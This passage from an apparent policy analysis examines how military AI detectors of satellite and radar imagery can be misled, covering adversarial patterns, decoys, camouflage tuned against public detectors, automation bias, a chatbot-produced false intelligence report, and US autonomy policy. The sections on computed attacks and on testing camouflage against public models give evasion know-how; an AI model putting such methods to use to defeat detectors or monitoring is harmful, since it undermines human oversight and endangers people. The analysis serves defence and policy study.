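The evidence for painted aircraft in Iran is much weaker. *Iran lừa Mỹ và Israel?*, an article on the Vietnamese site Soha, relays a claim by the Turkish news agency ILKHA that Iranian units painted full-size aircraft and helicopters on the ground for a few dollars each. Israel had released video of a strike that supposedly destroyed an Mi-17 helicopter, and the independent analyst Patricia Marins suggested the target might have been a painting on concrete. ILKHA said there was no independent confirmation from the United States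 or Israel. Someone also circulated a fabricated satellite picture of a strike on a painted aircraft, which is another reason for caution.

The United States also appears to have used decoys. *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes wreckage of an American flying decoy as the clearest evidence yet that US forces were using the type over Iran. The decoy is meant to deceive air defence crews and their radars, not satellites.

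### How the methods compare

Neither nets nor jammers depend much on which model the other side uses, because a net hides the object and a jammer overwhelms the sensor. A computed pattern leaves the object in plain view, so it works only if the model responds to it. No published study has tested all these methods side by side, so the table is a rough comparison based on how each works.

| Method | What its user must know | Cost | Effect on human analysts | After the other side updates its model |
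|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed pattern | The camera's resolution and a model similar to the target | Cheap to print, expensive to design and test | Little, and often conspicuous | May stop working |
| Tyres or stripes | Roughly what the model expects to see | Very low | May delay identification, but conspicuous | May stop working, but easy to replace |
| Camouflage net | The background and the type of sensor | Low | Can hide the object or its type | Mostly still works, though a model may learn to find nets |
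| Inflatable decoy | How the real object looks to each sensor | Low to moderate | Can mislead them | Still works if realistic |
| Painted aircraft | The aircraft's shape and size | Very low | May fail a close look | May stop working |
| Smoke | When the satellite will pass | Low, but paid at every pass | Hides the ground, but obviously | Still works |
| Laser dazzling | The satellite's position and the camera's wavelengths | High | Spoils part of the picture, but obviously | Still works |
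| Radar jamming | The radar's frequency and when it passes | Moderate to high | Spoils part of the picture, but obviously | Still works |

Most decoys mislead some sensors better than others. A painted aircraft has no height, so it casts no shadow. A painted shadow looks right at only one time of day, and flat paint reflects almost no signal back to a radar. An inflatable decoy casts a natural shadow, but it needs a metallic layer to reflect radar and a heater to imitate a warm engine.

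Ordinary smoke blocks visible light but lets radar through. A satellite in low orbit passes quickly and predictably, so a crew can light the smoke just beforehand, but this becomes a burden when dozens of satellites pass each day. A laser on the ground can flood a satellite's camera with light, but it has to track the satellite precisely and usually spoils only the part of the image around the laser.

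Smoke, lasers and strong jamming all alert the analyst that something is going on, as the bright strips in images of Crimea did. A computed attack has the advantage of giving no such warning, unless she opens the image and sees a brightly colored square on the tarmac.

### RAND's case against computed attacks

Zhang and colleagues at RAND concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. Their best argument is that a useful pattern would have to be at least as large as a football field, which they estimated after printed patches failed in the RAND and Georgetown desert test.

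They had in mind an aircraft watching from as far as 250 kilometres away, but their drone was about 400 metres from the Jeep. Through the same lens, a pattern 625 times as far away must be 625 times as wide to look the same size, so a 1.2-metre sheet would have to be 750 metres wide. Better lenses reduce that figure a great deal, but the sheet would still be too large for a vehicle to carry, so the method would suit only fixed sites.

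Their argument about knowledge is weaker. They say attackers would need to know a lot about the target model, but their own test on everyday photographs found that partial knowledge was nearly as good as full knowledge:

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack (73% without one) |
|---|---|
| Everything | 8% |
| The training data and the model's design | 10% |
| Only the design | 15% |
| Only the training data | 16% |
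| Neither | 18% |

Blurring the images that the least informed attacker learned from raised the last figure only to 20%. The researchers suggest that the photographs were so uniform that a similar model was easy to build. A real military's images may be harder to imitate. The attacker in this test could also edit every pixel, so the results suggest that the main obstacle is getting the pattern in front of the sensor rather than learning about the model.

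Zhang and colleagues also argue that crude methods often work better than computed attacks. Their scenario included intercepted radio calls as well as pictures, so they tested software that identifies speakers by voice. It was right 82% of the time on unaltered recordings. A computed change lowered this to 70%, added static to 56%, and a reduced sampling rate to 32%. But the comparison was unfair to the computed attack, which was designed to mislead software that transcribes speech, not software that recognises voices. Their report cites a newer computed attack on speaker recognition that succeeded 70% to 100% of the time when played over the air in a laboratory.

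An attacker has little reason to fool only the AI that analyzes radar images if the same equipment could also deceive the human analyst. A transmitter that can insert false content into a radar image could mislead both, if its operator can track the satellite's radar accurately enough. Reflectors show up as bright spots, which may prompt an analyst to look again.

### How long does a trick last?

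Finally, RAND argues that a defender who discovers an attack can easily retrain the model against that example. Experience at CENTCOM suggests that retraining was harder than RAND implies. Moore told CSIS that a model might be updated only twice a year. If a fix for the tyres took six months, she said, the opponent could put something else on the wings the next day. Her figures were illustrative. DefenseScoop reported that in 2024 CENTCOM was looking for tools that would let its own analysts build a new model in seven days or less.

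Speed matters because the two sides are in a race. If the opponent changes the covering at regular intervals, and each new one works until the defender updates the model, the share of time during which the model fails is:

(days to notice + days to update) / days between changes

If a ground crew changes the covering every 30 days, and the other side takes three days to notice and seven to update its model, the model fails a third of the time. If the update takes six months, the model always fails. Tyres and tarpaulins suit such frequent changes better than computed patterns do, because a crew can swap them in an afternoon, while each new computed pattern needs design and testing. But the crew has to keep finding coverings that the updated model doesn't recognise, and it may run out of ideas.

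### Where the two sides disagree

Computed attacks are getting easier to prepare, which is a reason to take them more seriously. Developers now build many systems on public models, and attacks computed on such models have worked on satellite classifiers and on a commercial OpenAI model. The underlying weakness is old, and in 2019 Jason Matheny, then director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that many AI techniques "were built without intelligent adversaries in mind" (Strout (2019), in *The 3 major security threats to AI*).

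But those transfer attacks changed image files rather than physical objects. A public model makes a pattern easier to design, but no easier to paint at the right size. The most careful overhead test of printed decals, published in 2026, found no sign that they worked. RAND's judgement therefore still looks right for a mobile launcher seen from orbit.

An adversarial pattern is easier to use at a large fixed site, where the owner has room for a big one and time to prepare it. The attack's success then depends mostly on how closely the secret model it targets resembles a public one, which neither side of the debate can check.

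RAND also left out adversarial attacks made through a hacked network, because an intruder with that much access could do more damage in other ways. But an intruder who wants to hide a single base for a year may prefer a subtle adversarial attack.

In RAND's scenario, people check the software's detections but see only a small share of everything else, so they would rarely catch a hidden vehicle. Automating these checks would mostly help decoys, because nobody would look at a dummy launcher before the system reported it as real. RAND left decoys and false alarms for later work, so its reassuring conclusion doesn't cover them.

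### Camouflage tested on a detector

An army can make ordinary camouflage better at fooling detectors without computing an adversarial pattern. It can photograph several arrangements of nets, paint and tarpaulins from above, run the pictures through public detectors and keep the arrangement with which they most often miss the vehicle. This requires no access to the enemy's model and no gradients, and the result can still hide the vehicle from people.

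Suppose each of 20 arrangements has an independent 10% chance of fooling a public detector. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

If an untested arrangement has a 10% chance of fooling the enemy's detector, and one that fools a public detector has a 30% chance, testing against the public detector triples the chance of success. The tested arrangement would still fail most of the time, but it costs little more than the camouflage the army was going to use anyway.

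The arrangement that does best in testing may have been lucky. If the army tests 20 arrangements on only ten pictures each, and every arrangement really works 10% of the time, there is a 77% chance that at least one will appear to work 30% of the time or more. Testing the best one again on new pictures would show whether it was lucky. Trying 20 arrangements will also probably find a weaker effect than a computed attack, which explores far more possibilities by adjusting thousands of colours at once.

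This kind of attack would be very hard to confirm from outside, because a camouflage net that someone has tested against a detector looks like any other. Russia's trucks carry at least two different patterns. Someone may have been testing which worked better against a detector, or two crews may just have painted their trucks differently.

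## How would a misled system affect targeting decisions and crises?

A person can normally review and reject a false alarm, but nobody is alerted to an object the system misses. Whether people reject a false alarm depends on how much time they have, how many alerts they face and how much they trust the software. In spring 2026, the US military came close to boarding a Chinese ship because an analyst had used a chatbot to write a false intelligence report, though nobody is known to have tricked the chatbot. A false alarm in orbit could be more dangerous because some of the satellites involved also warn of nuclear attack.

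### From detector to decision

If a pattern hides a mobile launcher from the detector, the later checks don't take place. Planners may treat the area as clear and send aircraft over it.

If the model gives a dummy launcher a confidence score of 0.9, an analyst opens that section of the satellite image. If she accepts the detection, other officers recheck the evidence, so several people have a chance to notice that the vehicle has a cold engine or hasn't moved for a month. If they all miss the signs, the side that fires wastes a missile on a decoy and may kill people nearby.

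A wrong label is often harder to catch than a false object because there is a real object at that location. An analyst who checks a "launcher" and finds a long truck under a net may see the launcher she expects. A second sensor can confirm the vehicle's position without showing what kind of vehicle it is. A launcher mislabelled as a "fuel truck" can also drop off the target list without anyone deciding to remove it.

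In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two of the US Navy's own F/A-18 jets for anti-ship missiles, shot one down and narrowly missed the other, according to Recently Heard's *Navy Warship Fired On US Fighter Jets Mistaken For Enemy Missiles*. The ship had been fending off real missiles and drones shortly before. Investigators found that the system it used to share tracks and identifications with other units had degraded, and that the captain had a poor understanding of the situation. They still judged the decisions to shoot wrong, given all the information available to the captain. The account mentions neither AI nor deception, so a crew under pressure can make this mistake without an adversarial attack.

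### What experiments show about human review

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated answer even when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in 1999 with students who watched gauges during a simulated flight. Some students had a computer aid that announced important events, and were told that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students noticed it only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, they followed it about two-thirds of the time.

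Those two results correspond to missing a real launcher and reporting one that isn't there. Trained analysts may do better than students, but they check far more images, often when tired.

People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in 100 did. A good detector helps because a much larger share of the images an analyst opens will contain a launcher. Decoys lower that share, so they may also make her worse at recognising the real launchers she sees.

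Training helps, but a little may not be enough. In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a person. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public and no lives depended on their answers, so the results may not apply in a military headquarters.

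Review therefore works best if the reviewer has evidence the attacker hasn't tampered with and enough time to use it. An analyst could also write down her own identification before seeing the software's label, so that the label would be less likely to sway her. But this takes longer, and a headquarters that strikes hundreds of targets a day may not allow the extra time.

### How an attack uses up an analyst's day

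The following numbers are invented. A detector searches 10,000 scenes, of which 100 contain a launcher. It has 90% recall and raises a false alarm on 1% of the empty scenes, so it produces 90 real alerts and 99 false ones, or 189 in total. An analyst has time to check 150 of them, chosen at random. On average, she sees:

150 × 90 / 189 = 71 launchers

The opponent then puts patterns on its launchers, which cut recall to 60%, and sets out decoys that add 200 alerts. Now 60 of 359 alerts are real, and the analyst sees only:

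150 × 60 / 359 = 25 launchers

The table separates the two parts of the attack.

| | No attack | Patterns only | Decoys only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged | 90 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| All alerts | 189 | 159 | 389 | 359 |
| Precision | 48% | 38% | 23% | 17% |
| Launchers among 150 checked | 71 | 57 | 35 | 25 |

In this example, the decoys do more damage than the patterns, even though they don't hide any launchers from the detector. The opponent can also use them without knowing anything about the model.

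The analyst will make mistakes too. Suppose she recognises 95% of the launchers she sees, but mistakes 5% of the ordinary false alarms and 20% of the decoys for launchers. Without an attack, she passes on about 72 sites, of which 68 are real. Under attack, she passes on about 43, of which only 24 are real. A commander who still assumes that nearly every site on the list is real would badly overestimate what a strike had achieved.

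Checking the highest-scoring alerts first could be worse than choosing at random. If the decoys look more like a textbook launcher than the real launchers do, all 200 could be at the top of the list, and the analyst would spend the whole day on decoys. If she checked all 359 alerts in an eight-hour shift, she would have 80 seconds for each one instead of more than three minutes, and she would probably accept more decoys.

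None of this would help with the 40 launchers that the detector missed, which are scattered among 9,641 scenes without an alert. A second analyst who checked 150 of those scenes at random would find less than one launcher on average. A radar or infrared search of the places where launchers are likely to be would be a better use of the analyst's time.

### The Chinese ship

Bresnick and Probasco cite the near-boarding of a Chinese ship during the Iran war as an example of the danger of mixing data sources. An intelligence report had wrongly claimed that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN first reported the incident in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

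Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which officers treated like any other. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely, discovered how it had been produced and stopped the operation. One of CNN's sources said the incident "almost started a war".

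The accounts don't mention deception by an opponent. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls the error a hallucination, meaning the chatbot made up its conclusion. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says the analyst misidentified the cargo, which puts more of the blame on the person. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that false public data contributed, but there is no evidence that it did.

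The case is still relevant to adversarial attacks because a forged shipping document could have led to the same report. The commanders saw a finished report in the usual format, with no indication that a chatbot had drawn the conclusion. If the report had marked which statements came from software and linked each to its source, the commanders would have known which statements to check and where to check them.

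Human review eventually worked, but it had advantages it would often lack in targeting. A boarding takes time to prepare, and the prospect of a confrontation with China gave officials a strong reason to check. Reviewers would have much less time before a strike on a launcher that may drive away in ten minutes. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and the military had no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in targeting.

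### False alarms and missed approaches in orbit

A false alarm can be dangerous even without AI or an attacker. In September 1983, sunlight reflected from clouds caused a Soviet satellite early-warning system to report that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles. A deliberate deception could be harder to dismiss, because its designer would try to make it look plausible.

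An officer's response to an alarm should depend on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose software raises an alarm for 95% of hostile approaches to a satellite and for 1% of harmless ones. In peacetime, perhaps one approach in 1,000 is hostile, so an approach that triggers an alarm has only a 9% chance of being hostile. In a crisis, the officer might think that one in 20 is hostile, which would raise that chance to 83%. An opponent's harmless inspection, or a third country's forged data, is therefore most likely to provoke a response when relations are worst.

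Real software may be less accurate than that. In the tests described earlier, a cargo delivery to the International Space Station received an alert score of 0.96 out of 1. An officer who moved a satellite after such an alarm would use fuel and perhaps lose some hours of service, while one who disabled the approaching satellite would have started a conflict.

The consequences also depend on which satellite appears to be the target. Some satellites warn of both nuclear and conventional missile launches. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argued in 2018 that a country could mistake an attack on such a satellite for preparation for a nuclear strike. A false alarm that something is approaching one of these satellites could cause the same fear without any attack.

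Missing a real approach could also set off a crisis. If a model labels an inspection satellite as debris, the defender may not discover the mistake until the satellite is minutes away from a valuable target. The defender then has no time to ask the owner for an explanation, and may take the disguise as proof of bad intent even if the owner only wanted to take photographs.

An opponent may also gain by making people doubt software that works. Suppose it hints during a crisis that it has corrupted the alert software, and the officer thinks there is a 50% chance that this is true. If corrupted software would raise an alarm half the time whatever happened, the chance that an alarm means an attack is now:

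(0.05 × 0.725) / (0.05 × 0.725 + 0.95 × 0.255) = 13%

The hint alone lowers the figure from 83% to 13%, even if nobody has tampered with the software. Repeated feints can have a similar effect, and they also use up the time a satellite can stay on alert. In August, Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, described a broader version of the problem, saying that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, 2026). He was not talking about orbit, but orbital analysts also rely almost entirely on digital data.

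An officer can settle many of these doubts with an independent observation. An approach in geostationary orbit often takes hours or days, which leaves time for an allied or commercial telescope to check where the satellite is. This is harder in low orbit, where a satellite may be out of view much of the time and a final burn may leave only minutes to check.

### Does AI make a crisis more dangerous?

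A misled system could affect targeting decisions partly because AI speeds up the sharing of intelligence. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads US Air Force Special Operations Command, told Congress in May that his troops had used AI "bots" during the Iran war to convert top secret intelligence to a lower classification within seconds, so they could share it with drone operators (Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026)). This gets useful information to the people who need it, but it also leaves less time for someone to notice that the original was wrong or that the converted version has lost a caveat.

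Shared software can also repeat one mistake in many places. If three headquarters use different methods, and each has an independent 10% chance of accepting a particular decoy, all three will accept it 0.1% of the time. If they all rely on one detector with the same 10% chance of error and add no checks of their own, all three will accept it 10% of the time. Their agreement may look like confirmation, although it comes from a single source. This is a practical concern because every US combatant command uses Maven, though each may also have its own data and analysts.

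People also make terrible mistakes without AI. The crew of the USS Gettysburg mistook two friendly jets for missiles. Software doesn't get tired, and it could have warned them that both were following the path of returning jets. More frequent monitoring can also make a surprise attack harder, which gives both sides less reason to strike first.

A computer war game provides some experimental support for this view. Marine Insight's *Chinese AI system cuts simulated coastguard weapons use risk* describes the game, in which a Chinese coastguard vessel protected fishing boats from four to six foreign vessels. The coastguard vessel used lethal weapons in 0.3% of scenarios with an existing rule-based system and in none with the new AI system. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs, since a system with a true rate of 0.3% would still have a 41% chance of using no lethal weapons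 in 300 runs. The game also involved surveillance and low-level harassment, but no opponent tried to corrupt the AI's data.

The case for AI is therefore stronger if a military uses the time it saves to check more evidence. If detection takes one minute instead of 30, an officer can use the other 29 to request a second image. If the military instead uses those 29 minutes to strike sooner, an opponent who misleads the detector faces fewer checks than before. Checking more evidence requires commanders to act more slowly than they could, which is hard to do in a war.

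### Lawful tricks and the duty to check

The law of war permits most of the deceptions discussed so far. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples of lawful ruses. A pattern that makes a launcher look like empty ground is camouflage, whether it deceives a person or a model. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

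The treaty forbids perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by making them believe that the law entitles someone to protection, with the intent to betray that belief. Soldiers commit perfidy, for example, if they pretend to be wounded and then open fire. Painting a red cross on a launcher is unlawful even if nobody dies as a result, because separate rules protect the emblem.

AI models create a case the treaty's drafters did not foresee. A pattern that looks like random blotches to people could make a detector label a launcher "ambulance". No person would have seen a protected sign, but the attacker would have used the protection given to ambulances to keep the launcher safe, and might then fire it. It is debatable whether fooling a machine counts under the treaty. The treaty refers to the confidence of an adversary, which seems to mean people, but an officer who trusts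 the label would also be deceived.

The laws of war generally allow misinformation, but a ruse is lawful only if it breaks none of their other rules. Corrupting a model so that it directs missiles at civilian lorries would therefore be hard to defend as a lawful ruse.

Even when an opponent uses deception, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that it isn't. What is feasible depends on the time and sensors available. If a commander knows that the opponent uses decoys or disguises launchers as lorries, a detector's score alone is weaker evidence, and a second look is more likely to be required. Under the treaty, commanders who are in doubt must presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a school or a house, is civilian.

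### US and allied policy

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Federation of American Scientists, a US research group, noted at the time that the directive's list of possible causes of failure included human error, failures of human-machine interaction and enemy cyber attacks. The list also includes spoofing and decoys. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and calls for realistic testing against adversaries who adapt.

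The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 without changing its basic approach. According to Breaking Defense (2023), it sets requirements but doesn't prohibit any particular weapon. Some autonomous weapons need a review by senior officials, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive most of it "in cases of urgent military need". In a later article, Breaking Defense (2023) cited a 2019 Pentagon statement that no weapon had yet needed the review. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

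On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum called NSPM-11 ordered another revision within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. That put the deadline at 3 September. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the revision as still pending and argued that it should tighten definitions that people often confuse. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

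The definitions matter for surveillance because the directive covers weapons. Software that only proposes targets doesn't select and engage them by itself, so a detector or decision support system can influence a strike without counting as an autonomous weapon. CSIS argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. That would make a misled detector at the start of the chain harder to overlook, but it could also extend a slow review to software that a military has to retrain quickly after an attack.

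The directive requires human judgement but sets no minimum time for a decision or number of independent sources, so it doesn't guarantee much scrutiny. An officer who approves 100 targets in an hour has an average of 36 seconds for each and may do little more than confirm what the software proposed. A CNN source quoted by Hindustan Times said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire.

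The US is meanwhile trying to field military AI faster. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to spread AI across the department and remove bureaucratic barriers. On 30 September, he created Project Agincourt, which is intended to lead to a military command for autonomous warfare. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the project will prototype a way of buying systems that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. A joint task force is to handle operational testing. Army guidance issued a day later aims to speed up autonomous reconnaissance, surveillance and target acquisition so that units have it by fiscal year 2028. Rapid testing could help against adversarial attacks if it includes an opponent who adapts, as DARPA's red-team programme does. Testing only on ordinary images would not show how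 a system performs under attack.

Allied policies have similar aims but are general. NATO's 2021 principles for AI call for testing each system's safety, security and robustness throughout its life, and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly. Britain's 2022 policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration, now endorsed by more than 50 countries, that addresses automation bias directly. It says states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits, so that they don't trust it too much. The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't specify how much training is enough.
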